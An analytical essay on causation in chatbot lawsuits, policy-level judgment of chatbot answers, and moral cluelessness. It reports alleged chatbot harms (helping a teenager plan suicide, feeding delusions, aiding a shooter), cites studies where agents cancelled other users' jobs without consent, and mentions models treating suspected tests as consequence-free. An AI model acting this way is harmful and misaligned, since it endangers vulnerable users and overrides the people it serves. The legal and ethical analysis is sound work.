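Someone who sues over an injury must prove two kinds of cause. Conduct is a factual cause if it contributed to the injury at all, which courts usually decide with the but-for test. It is a proximate cause if it is also close enough to the injury, or made the injury foreseeable enough, for the defendant to be liable. Suppose the chatbot's advice to rest delays Ruth's trip to hospital by a day, and a falling tree hits her car on the way. She would have missed the tree if she had gone the evening before, so the advice is a factual cause of her injury. It isn't a proximate cause, because the danger of bad advice about chest pain is an untreated heart problem, not a falling tree.

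The baseline for the but-for test depends on the type of claim. Courts usually compare what the defendant did with what a careful defendant would have done, not with a world without the defendant. The petition that led to San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) covered eight cases. In all of them, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing, designed it defectively and failed to warn users. For the testing claim, the baseline is the ChatGPT that OpenAI would have released after proper tests. For the design claim, it is a version without the features the plaintiffs object to, such as flattery and a lasting memory of intimate details. For the warning claim, it is the same ChatGPT with a warning, and the plaintiffs have to show that somebody would have read the warning and acted on it. A claim over a death could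 therefore meet the but-for test under one baseline but not under another.

In California, jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales* for this test. That 1991 decision concerned a boy who drowned on a trip with a friend's family. The jury found the friend's parents careless but did not find that their carelessness was a "proximate cause" of the death. The state's supreme court held that this term could mislead jurors into looking for the cause nearest to the death in time or place.

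The substantial factor test is closer to the but-for test than its name suggests. Under California's standard jury instructions, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial but needn't be the only cause. Conduct normally doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. The main exception is for separate causes that were each enough to produce the harm. Both assistants that recommended Marta's lethal dose would therefore qualify, as they do under the NESS test. But jurors in most chatbot cases would still have to consider whether the user would have died anyway.

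### When a later choice breaks the chain

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and Honoré argued that people stop tracing a harm backwards when they reach a free, deliberate and informed human act. If someone drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken and a breeze spreads the flames, the smoker caused the fire. But if the flames are dying out and a stranger pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it. An act doesn't break the causal chain if the person acting was a young child, seriously mentally ill, under threat or badly mistaken about the facts. They treated persuasion separately from physical causes, since a persuader gives someone a reason to act but leaves the decision to them. The law can still hold the persuader responsible.

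American courts rely more on foreseeability. Someone else's later act, even a crime, doesn't excuse the defendant if the chance of such an act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who ignores a broken lock after several burglaries can't escape liability by pointing out that the next burglar chose to break in.

Courts used to treat suicide as a choice that nearly always broke the chain of causation between a defendant's conduct and the death. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision killed himself months later, and the US Supreme Court held that the railway had not proximately caused his death. Later courts made exceptions for defendants whose conduct left the person unable to understand or control what they were doing, and for hospitals, jails and others with a duty to look after the person. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California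 appeals court added that someone who intentionally causes serious distress can be liable for a resulting suicide even if the victim was still able to choose.

It is unclear whether a chatbot company has a duty to prevent a user's suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to impose such a duty on pastors who had counselled a young man before his death. OpenAI could argue that it has even less of a duty than a pastor. The plaintiffs could reply that the pastors had not encouraged the suicide, which is what they accuse ChatGPT of doing.

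That accusation also supports a different kind of claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that four of the eight cases in the petition use negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness. California makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. Such a law exists because people may act on encouragement, so the fact that the victim acted on it would be a strange reason to excuse a defendant who broke the law. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the encouragement made a difference, and that a company can "deliberately" encourage someone through a chatbot.

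### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product, as Watwe (2025) reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They allege that ChatGPT helped Adam plan his death and write a note, and discouraged him from leaving a sign where his family might notice it. According to Fortune (2025), they also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them.

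OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported. The table shows how the main arguments relate to causation.

| Argument | Type | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Parents: ChatGPT should have ended the conversations | Baseline | Adam would have lived if it had |
| OpenAI: he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT | Preexisting cause | He would have died anyway |
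| OpenAI: ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times | Baseline | It already gave the careful answer, which did not save him |
| OpenAI: he misused ChatGPT and broke its rules | Intervening choice | His own acts caused his death |

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts raise the chance that he would have died even without ChatGPT, but they don't make it likely, because most people who have suicidal thoughts never attempt suicide. By contrast, Marta's undetected bleed would have killed her at noon without anyone deciding anything.

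Adam's prior risk also matters less than how much the conversations raised it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 teenagers with his history would have died over the same months without a chatbot, and 3 in 1,000 after conversations like his. The probability that the conversations were necessary for such a death is then at least 2/3, which satisfies the doubling-of-risk rule, even though all of these teenagers already had suicidal thoughts. If the figures were 10 and 12 in 1,000, the probability could be as low as 1/6. Nobody knows the real figures, and no ethical trial could measure them. This could hurt the parents' case more than OpenAI's, because the parents have the burden of proof.

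If the history only made Adam easier to harm, it is a much weaker defence. Under the eggshell skull rule, a defendant who carelessly injures an unusually fragile person is liable for the whole injury. The history may even help the parents. OpenAI says that Adam told ChatGPT about his earlier suicidal thoughts, which would make his death more foreseeable.

The 100 times ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help could be evidence that it behaved much as a careful adviser would. They could also suggest that better answers would have made no difference, since he received many good ones and still died. But his parents compare what happened with what would have happened if the conversation had stopped, and the failure of advice in a conversation that continued is weak evidence about that. Good messages also don't excuse bad ones. A doctor who urged a patient to see a specialist 100 times and then helped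 them plan a suicide would still be to blame. And if the system recognised the danger 100 times, a jury might wonder why it did nothing else.

OpenAI also blamed "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*. OpenAI pointed out that its rules required Adam to have a parent's permission and barred him from using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

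Breaking a rule matters to causation only if following it would have changed the outcome. Adam might have had the same conversations with his parents' permission, though parents who had been asked might have watched him more closely. The rule against bypassing safety measures is more relevant, because harmful answers that ChatGPT gave only after Adam bypassed them depended partly on what he did. But in California, misuse is a complete defence to a claim about a defective product only if it was too extraordinary to foresee. A company that bans a use and builds safeguards against it has evidently foreseen it. If a jury found that Adam had been careless with a foreseeable danger, it could reduce the damages instead of rejecting the claim. It would also have to consider his age and state of mind.

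OpenAI will find it harder to rely on earlier risk factors in the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his suicide. The family alleges that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. In *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, by the public broadcaster KQED, his father says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If Mathias also used "flourishing" in what he wrote on the back of a painting, as KQED describes, that is some evidence that the conversations influenced him. The police finding is weaker evidence, because ruling out other causes points to ChatGPT only if the police considered every possible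 cause, and teenagers can hide distress from everyone around them.

### Two deaths after the same conversations

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first of the wrongful-death cases. Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her claims about design and warnings to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, so the judge did not decide whether the chatbot caused her son's death. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

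The Soelberg cases separate two easily confused causal questions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). His estate sued OpenAI in federal court over his suicide.

OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the second suit, arguing that the state case covered the same issues. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he reasoned that a claim about missing warnings depends on which risks the company knew about, and that OpenAI might have known about a risk of self-harm but not of violence against others, or the reverse. He did not decide what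 had caused either death.

The same messages could therefore be a proximate cause of one death and not of the other. Soelberg's state of mind matters to both deaths. If he believed that his mother was trying to kill him, his acts were not informed in Hart and Honoré's sense and are less likely to break the chain of causation. The plaintiffs would still need to show that ChatGPT had produced or worsened this belief. If he was already badly deluded before he started using it, his illness makes it easier to argue that his acts did not break the chain, but harder to prove that ChatGPT was a factual cause. His mother's estate has an advantage over his because she took no part in these conversations, so nobody can say that her own misuse of ChatGPT contributed to her death.

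### Crimes by other people

Choosing to commit a mass shooting is the clearest example of a choice that Hart and Honoré would expect to break the chain of causation. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University in April 2025 alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. The widow has also had to answer a free speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. That defence could protect OpenAI even if she proved causation.

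In the suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew of the risk because it had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning", but did not tell the police (Michigan Public, 2026). Seven suits followed in April, and people who were present at the shooting filed another 30 in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

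If the plaintiffs can prove that the account was flagged, OpenAI will find it difficult to call the attack unforeseeable. Factual cause will be harder to prove, at least for the claim that OpenAI should have called the police. The baseline for that claim is what would have happened if OpenAI had called, and the call would have prevented the shooting only if the police had taken it seriously, found the attacker in time and had legal grounds to act. In the Florida case, the plaintiffs can point to the help the gunman allegedly received, but the defense can reply that he could have found the same information elsewhere.

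### Where the cases stand

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered 12 California cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, to proceed together under one judge, which Adam's father had opposed. The order also paused challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, writes that the litigation could last for years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The Habib case and three others filed in October are likely to join the group.

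Courts may be able to decide some suits without settling who caused a death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October. The complaints mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe. A state can generally prove that a company misled the public without proving that the product killed a particular person, so OpenAI could lose these cases and still win *Raine*.

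The closest thing to a precedent is a March 2026 verdict, described in SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. The verdict suggests that jurors can accept that months of private app use caused harm. But it doesn't bind courts hearing chatbot cases, and the question of whether the user's own choice intervened is more pressing when the harm is suicide.

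### What the chat logs can prove

Most disputes about whether one person talked another into something depend on memory, but in a chatbot case the company may have every message and the time it was sent. Courts can order companies to hand over these records, as a San Francisco judge did in April 2026 for the logs of an alleged stalker, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

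In *Raine*, a complete chat log could show whether Adam had a plan before ChatGPT discussed one, what he did each time ChatGPT directed him to seek help, and whether he got harmful answers only by bypassing a safeguard. The public can't check most of this yet. OpenAI said the parents' complaint included parts of the chats that "require more context", and it filed the fuller text under seal, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*.

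Even the full log contains only the conversations that took place, and nobody can test what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had ended the conversation. He might have talked to his mother or gone to another chatbot. His parents, friends and doctors can testify about which was more likely, and the jury will have to estimate the rest.

The number of lawsuits doesn't help with that estimate. The plaintiffs' petition cites OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If those users died by suicide at roughly the world's average rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, there would be about 63,000 such deaths a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some of those people would have discussed their plans with it. The number of lawsuits also leaves out any deaths that a chatbot helped to prevent, because nobody sues over those.

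## Judging a response as part of a policy

A language model assigns the same probabilities to its possible answers whenever it receives the same message in the same context, so a developer can't change how it answers one sender without changing how it answers the others. A common question may reach a popular chatbot many thousands of times. In practice, the developer is therefore choosing a policy, and it is natural to compare that policy with another policy for the same senders.

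### One question from a million people

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot how to fast for three days. One per cent of them take diabetes medicine that makes fasting dangerous but don't mention it. The developer can have the chatbot explain how to fast safely, with a warning for people who take such medicine, or have it decline and tell everyone to ask a doctor. Many people who get no guidance fast anyway and do it badly. Some who get guidance skip the warning. The table uses invented figures to show how many people end up in hospital under each policy.

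| Senders | Guidance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 990,000 who don't take the medicine | 99 (1 in 10,000) | 495 (5 in 10,000) |
| 10,000 who take it | 200 (1 in 50) | 100 (1 in 100) |
| Total | 299 | 595 |

Guidance is the better policy because it halves the total number of people in hospital, even though it puts 100 more people with diabetes there. Samir is one of the 200 people with diabetes who are hospitalized under guidance. His risk was 2% with guidance and 1% with a refusal, so by Tian and Pearl's bounds there is at least a 50% chance that a refusal would have kept him out of hospital. The people who benefited can't make a similar case, because nobody knows who would have collapsed without guidance.

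The verdict also depends on who is asking. If s is the share of senders who take the medicine, guidance is better only when

0.0004 × (1 − s) > 0.01 × s,

which means when s is below about 3.8%. On a general chatbot it is 1%. In an app for people with diabetes it might be 60%, and the same words should then get a refusal.

### How developers use the idea

Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so the version published in January 2026 suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the message in that context and asking which way of responding would be best overall. Claude should decline some requests even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm others. It can help with other requests even if most senders mean harm, because the possible damage is small or the benefits are large.

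If one sender in a million is malicious and does damage h, while each honest sender gains b from the answer, refusing is better only if h is more than about a million times b. Instructions for spreading a deadly virus could do that much damage, but a lesson in picking locks could not.

OpenAI relies more on rules. Its equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), introduced the principle of minimising harm by noting that AI systems interact with hundreds of millions of people. It set default answers to many kinds of request while accepting that they wouldn't suit every user. OpenAI reasoned that a model can't practically work out each answer from general principles during a conversation, and would be less predictable if it tried.

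The company replaced that version in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts more weight on good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm now includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one and calls its principles "deontological", meaning that they tell the model which acts to do or avoid. But a company can adopt such rules for consequentialist reasons, such as predictability across hundreds of millions of users.

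Mowshowitz quotes a new rule that a model must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. The rule makes most sense as a policy applied over many runs. A model that suspects a test may be 99.9% likely to be right in any one run, but if it disregarded side effects in a million such runs, it would be wrong about a thousand times.

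### Small chances, small effects and rules

Derek Parfit discussed this kind of error in a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) on mistakes in "moral mathematics". One mistake is to ignore very small chances. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who disregard any risk of one in a million. If each of a reactor's many components has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and there are many reactors, the engineers will soon have taken the risk a million times.

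Another mistake is to ignore very small effects. In Parfit's example, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the current to a thousand victims by an imperceptible amount, and together they leave the victims in agony. A chatbot that made each user very slightly less willing to apologise after a quarrel could do a lot of damage in the same way. Parfit had to explain why each torturer acts wrongly when the other 999 would have caused the agony anyway, which leads to the difficulties with group harm covered earlier. The chatbot's developer can't say that others would have caused the damage anyway, because the developer is in effect responsible for what the chatbot does to all of its users.

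Act consequentialists judge each act by its own consequences, while rule consequentialists ask whether it follows the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. J. J. C. Smart accused rule consequentialists of "rule worship" because they would follow a rule even when they could see that breaking it would do more good.

This objection has less force against a chatbot's policy. If a conversation shows that the sender is an exception, the policy can make that exception for everyone whose conversation shows the same thing. Otherwise, an act consequentialist also has to average over the people who might be writing. In the fasting example, an unknown sender's chance of ending up in hospital is 299 in a million with guidance and 595 in a million with a refusal, so both theories recommend guidance. The theories can still disagree when people change their messages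 because they know the policy, or when the effect of one answer depends on what the chatbot tells everyone else.

### What Samir is owed

Samir could object that he asked about his own body and got an answer designed for many people. Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon take this kind of complaint seriously because they hold that a principle must be justifiable to each person it affects. A developer might reply that every sender would have agreed to the policy beforehand, because it lowers the average risk. That reply works for someone who doesn't know which group they are in, but not for Samir, who knew he took the medicine and whose risk the guidance doubled.

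A better policy would have the chatbot first ask whether the user takes diabetes medicine, then guide those who say no and refuse those who say yes. If everyone answers truthfully, the number in hospital falls to 199. If one in five people who take the medicine wrongly says no, it falls to 219, still well below 299. Samir therefore has a strong complaint against a developer who could easily have added the question and didn't.

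He may also deserve compensation even if nobody could have found a better policy. Many countries recommend vaccines to almost everyone and compensate the few people the vaccines injure.

### Which messages count as the same?

To imagine everyone who might send a message, we have to decide how similar another message must be to count. The first draft of the Model Spec, announced in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), contrasts a person who wants tips for getting away with shoplifting with a shopkeeper who wants to know which methods to look out for. Under that draft, the model should help only the shopkeeper, although much of the same information would serve both. Grouping these messages together would mean refusing the shopkeeper too, but if we count only messages with identical wording, there may be only one sender and no range of intentions to consider.

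How we group messages matters when a model answers one message and must guess who else would write something like it. The grouping doesn't affect a comparison of two whole policies, because the total number of people each policy harms stays the same however we sort their messages.

The policy can also change the mix of people who send a given message. If 1,000 shopkeepers and 100 thieves ask about shoplifting, and half of the thieves learn to say they own a shop, nearly 5% of the apparent shopkeepers are thieves. A developer who estimated the policy's value from old logs would miss this, because the logs were recorded before thieves had a reason to lie.

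### Groups that always lose

Suppose the chatbot's users ask 100 questions like the one about fasting, and guidance has the same effects on each. If each person belongs to the endangered 1% on exactly one question, everyone benefits overall. Each person's risk of a hospital visit rises by one percentage point once and falls by 0.04 points 99 times, which means about three fewer visits per 100 people. But if the same 10,000 people are in danger every time, each of them can expect one extra hospital visit, while everyone else avoids only 0.04 visits. The average effect per question is the same in both cases.

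People with a chronic illness could easily be in the second position, since general health advice often doesn't fit them. Li and colleagues, in their comparison of AI with social media, warn that an average can hide harm to a subgroup. They add that poorly designed subgroup analyses produce unreliable findings, so a developer who checks hundreds of groups will find some that appear worse off only by chance.

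A developer who finds a real group of this kind has to decide how much its losses matter. In the fasting example, guidance prevents 396 hospital visits among people who don't take the medicine and causes 100 among those who do. Refusal is the better policy if a visit among those who take the medicine counts as more than 3.96 times as bad as one among those who don't. Consequentialism alone doesn't rule out such a weight, and someone who thinks the worst-off should come first might well choose a higher one.

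### When everyone gets the same mistake

Suppose a million people ask a question that doctors get wrong 1% of the time. If each person asks a different doctor, and the doctors make mistakes independently, almost exactly 10,000 people get a wrong answer. If they all ask a model that has a 1% chance of being wrong and gives everyone the same answer, the number is either zero or a million. The expected number is 10,000 either way, but a million mistakes at once could overwhelm hospitals. Anthropic's constitution notes that copies of a model share the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. On the other hand, a developer who discovers the mistake can correct it for everyone at once.

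Correlated errors can also cause the same people to be rejected every time. If ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, almost no good applicant is rejected by all ten. If the employers all use the same model, and it makes the same judgment about an applicant each time, one good applicant in ten is rejected by all ten.

Consulting several copies of a model is a weak safeguard when the copies start from the same misleading evidence. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which four agents had to reach a joint decision. The evidence they all had pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. A single agent that had all the evidence was right nearly every time. For most families of models, though, groups reached the right decision after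 discussion only 17–36% of the time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of runs.

When agents make similar choices, the group can do worse even if no single choice is a mistake. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs between them, depending on how many sent their requests to a resource called A. Groups using a model called Sol completed an average of 5.12 jobs when all nine agents' prompts contained the same number, and 7.25 when each prompt contained a different number. Yet agents chose A almost equally often in the two conditions (160 and 158 times out of 216), so measuring only the average agent's behavior would not have revealed the difference.

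### When everyone has their own agent

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used five models and 77 simulated scenarios to study what happens when people with competing requests each have an agent. The baseline was a single agent that served everybody. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams with one agent per researcher achieved 30% if the agents could message each other and 7% if they couldn't. Agents in larger teams were also more passive. Among those using Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did anything at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

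GPT and Qwen agents instead cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so the group did better while particular users lost work they had asked for. Those users are in a similar position to Samir, except that the agents took something from them directly.

In another setting, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving somebody's routine visit. When Opus 5 agents failed to get an urgent patient seen in time, they had usually booked a later day. As a policy, this leaves urgent patients waiting, even if sparing one routine patient the inconvenience can seem considerate. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent not to offer urgent patients alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers,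 and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, the urgent patient was seen in time and the displaced patient got a new appointment in 95.3% of cases, up from 70.5%. The single agent without those instructions achieved both in 84.3% of cases.

Much of the damage in the clinic therefore came from the policy the agents shared, and changing it helped more than merging them into one. This may not hold in other settings. When agents ordered food or booked trips for a group, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did, and written rules against overriding other users only partly reduced the difference. Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios so that requests would compete, so the results don't measure how often people's agents interfere with each other in ordinary use.

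An ordinary trial could miss these effects completely. If an experimenter gave agents to a few randomly chosen researchers, each agent would have little competition for the computing budget and might do very well. To learn what happens when everyone has an agent, the experimenter would have to randomise whole laboratories or clinics, because the no-interference assumption fails within each one.

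## Effects too remote to predict

Anyone comparing outputs or policies has to stop counting consequences at some point, even though the consequences continue. Philosophers have asked whether this makes it impossible to judge acts by their results. The problem is worst for consequentialists, but Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, points out that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so other theories face it too.

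James Lenman published the best-known version of the argument in 2000. Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, quotes Lenman's story about Richard, a bandit in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. After killing everyone else in a village, Richard spares a pregnant woman, Angie, on a whim. If Angie was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, then Richard's mercy helped bring about Hitler's crimes. Richard couldn't have known this, and we know just as little about where our own acts will lead.

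MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out Lenman's argument against consequentialism. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell which act is right. We couldn't even tell whether Hitler was wrong to start the Holocaust, because his decision also changed who would be born afterwards. But we do know that he acted wrongly, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism must be false.

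### Why remote effects don't fade or cancel

G. E. Moore suggested that the effects of an act become trivial with time, and J. J. C. Smart compared them to fading ripples on a pond. Greaves replies with the example of helping an old lady across the road. Stopping slightly delays you, her and the people you both meet on the way home. Some of these people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, who does different things and has different descendants. The number of people whose existence depends on your stopping grows with each generation.

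The good and bad effects don't reliably cancel out, because the sum of many random effects tends to move away from zero as their number grows. Suppose that helping the old lady does 1 unit of foreseeable good and has 10,000 remote effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit, independently of the others. The remote effects will typically add up to about 80 units in one direction or the other, so the chance that helping turns out better overall is only 50.4%.

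Shiller argues that the effects may fade after all if some events are truly random. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't affect which card you draw after a fair shuffle. Similarly, Hitler could not have existed without Angie, but after two thousand years of chance events, sparing her may hardly have changed the probability that someone like him would come to power. Shiller wouldn't call an act's effects massive if the act changed the probability of a genocide by 10⁻²⁰. But *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of human extinction by the same amount would be worth far more than a billion lives, because so many people could live in the future. Someone who counts all those lives can't ignore an effect just because it is that unlikely.

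Some philosophers, mentioned in an earlier section, doubt that there is any fact about what would have happened otherwise, particularly if some events are random. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that determinism doesn't solve the problem. "Going to the pub" instead of helping the old lady could mean arriving at any of countless moments. Arriving at one millisecond might lead to a world full of Einsteins, and arriving at the next to a world full of Stalins. Even if God told you which was which, you couldn't time your arrival that precisely. Hájek calls this problem "clumsiness". Again, one response is to assign probabilities to many possible futures.

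### When the unknowns are symmetrical

Many remote effects cancel out when we compare the expected values of two acts. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, and each story about how helping could do this has an equally plausible counterpart about walking past. Greaves argues that we should give both stories the same probability. If we do, they don't affect which act has the higher expected value. In the example with 10,000 remote effects, helping still has an expected value 1 unit higher, even though it has an almost 50% chance of turning out worse.

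In a reply that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, Richard Chappell argues that saving a life is no less important just because much larger stakes depend on things we can't predict.

Lenman objects that this reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, under which we give possibilities equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can contradict itself. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, the chance that it is red is 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but 1/4 if you divide them into "red", "blue", "green" and "yellow".

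Greaves accepts that the principle fails in this general form, but argues that some restricted version must be true. We rely on one when we give an unfamiliar coin a 1/2 chance of landing heads, and medical researchers often do so when they choose a starting probability for their analysis. Greaves can't say exactly what the restriction is, but the stories about the old lady come in matching pairs, while the colours of books don't, so equal probabilities seem much easier to defend for the old lady. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves can't separate such cases from harder ones.

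### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves describes cases like the old lady's as "simple" cluelessness. In "complex" cluelessness, we have some reason to think that one act would systematically have better remote effects, some reason to think that the other would, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Mogensen's example is a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends an average of $7,500 on giving a critically ill child an experience such as a day as Batman's sidekick. In 2018, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, could save a young child's life for about $4,500. The bednets seem clearly better, but saving children may also increase the population. Parents may instead have fewer children once they expect them to survive, and studies disagree about whether this fully offsets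 the increase. A larger population could damage the environment, but it could also produce more inventions. These arguments rest on different kinds of evidence, and no argument on one side has an exact counterpart on the other, so nothing justifies treating them as equally strong.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, give the example some illustrative numbers. Bednets are worth 10 to the child they save, and a wish is worth 1 to the child who gets it. The future is worth −100 if humanity depletes its resources and 50 if it doesn't. The probability of depletion is 30% if the donation goes to Make-A-Wish. If it goes to bednets, the evidence allows any probability p from 30% to 80%. The expected values are

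wish: 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6

bednets: 10 + p × (−100) + (1 − p) × 50 = 60 − 150p.

The value of the bednets can therefore range from 15 to −60, and they are the better choice only if p is below 36%. If they did twice as much good for the child, the threshold would rise only to about 43%. In simple cluelessness, by contrast, even a tiny foreseeable benefit is enough to decide between two otherwise equal acts.

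### One probability or a range

Mogensen explores what follows if we represent our uncertainty by a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Under the maximality rule, we should prefer one act to another only if its expected value is higher under every probability in the set. Bednets and wishes are then incomparable, so we may choose either. The best argument for this approach is that the evidence doesn't support one exact number. A donor who settled on 35% would choose bednets and one who settled on 37% would choose wishes, though neither could justify the difference.

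The approach can also lead people to turn down a guaranteed profit. In an example from Adam Elga, you are offered two bets in quick succession. Suppose both are on whether it will rain on a certain day, and your probability of rain ranges from 10% to 80%. The first bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses you $10 if it rains. The second pays $15 if it rains and loses you $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one, because the first is favourable when the probability of rain is below 60% and the second when it is above 40%. Neither bet is favourable on every probability in your range, so the maximality rule allows you to decline both.

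Elga concludes that rational people should have sharp probabilities. Mogensen notes that one could instead hold that declining both bets is irrational but declining either one alone is permissible. Even if we should all have sharp probabilities, a donor can't use Elga's argument to choose between 35% and 37%. *Should you go with your best guess?* adds that claims that sharp probabilities lead to better decisions often assume the probabilities in dispute. Elga's argument avoids that circularity because the $5 is guaranteed whatever the weather.

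Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, explains our unease differently. On this view, a donor can have a best guess and still expect further evidence to change it a lot. That would be a good reason to do more research before donating, but it wouldn't make the two charities incomparable.

The set of probabilities also can't be too wide. Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that the widest possible sets can prevent us from learning. For example, if your set includes every degree of confidence that an urn contains mostly green balls, some of its members are so close to 0 or 1 that a hundred draws barely change them, and the range stays as wide as it was before.

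Greaves remains undecided about how serious the problem is. She points out that choosing a job, going to war and giving up caffeine all involve reasons on both sides that are hard to weigh. Most people make such decisions without being paralysed. Mogensen is inclined to think bednets are the better choice, but doesn't know of a decision theory that supports this conclusion without understating our uncertainty.

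### Leaving out what we can't judge

Many people would ignore the remote effects and give to the charity that saves a child's life. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this intuition into a theory, which they call bracketing. In its "bottom-up" version, we set aside everyone for whom it is unclear which act is better, then add up the effects on everyone else. In the charity example, we set aside future generations, so the total is 10 for bednets and 1 for a wish.

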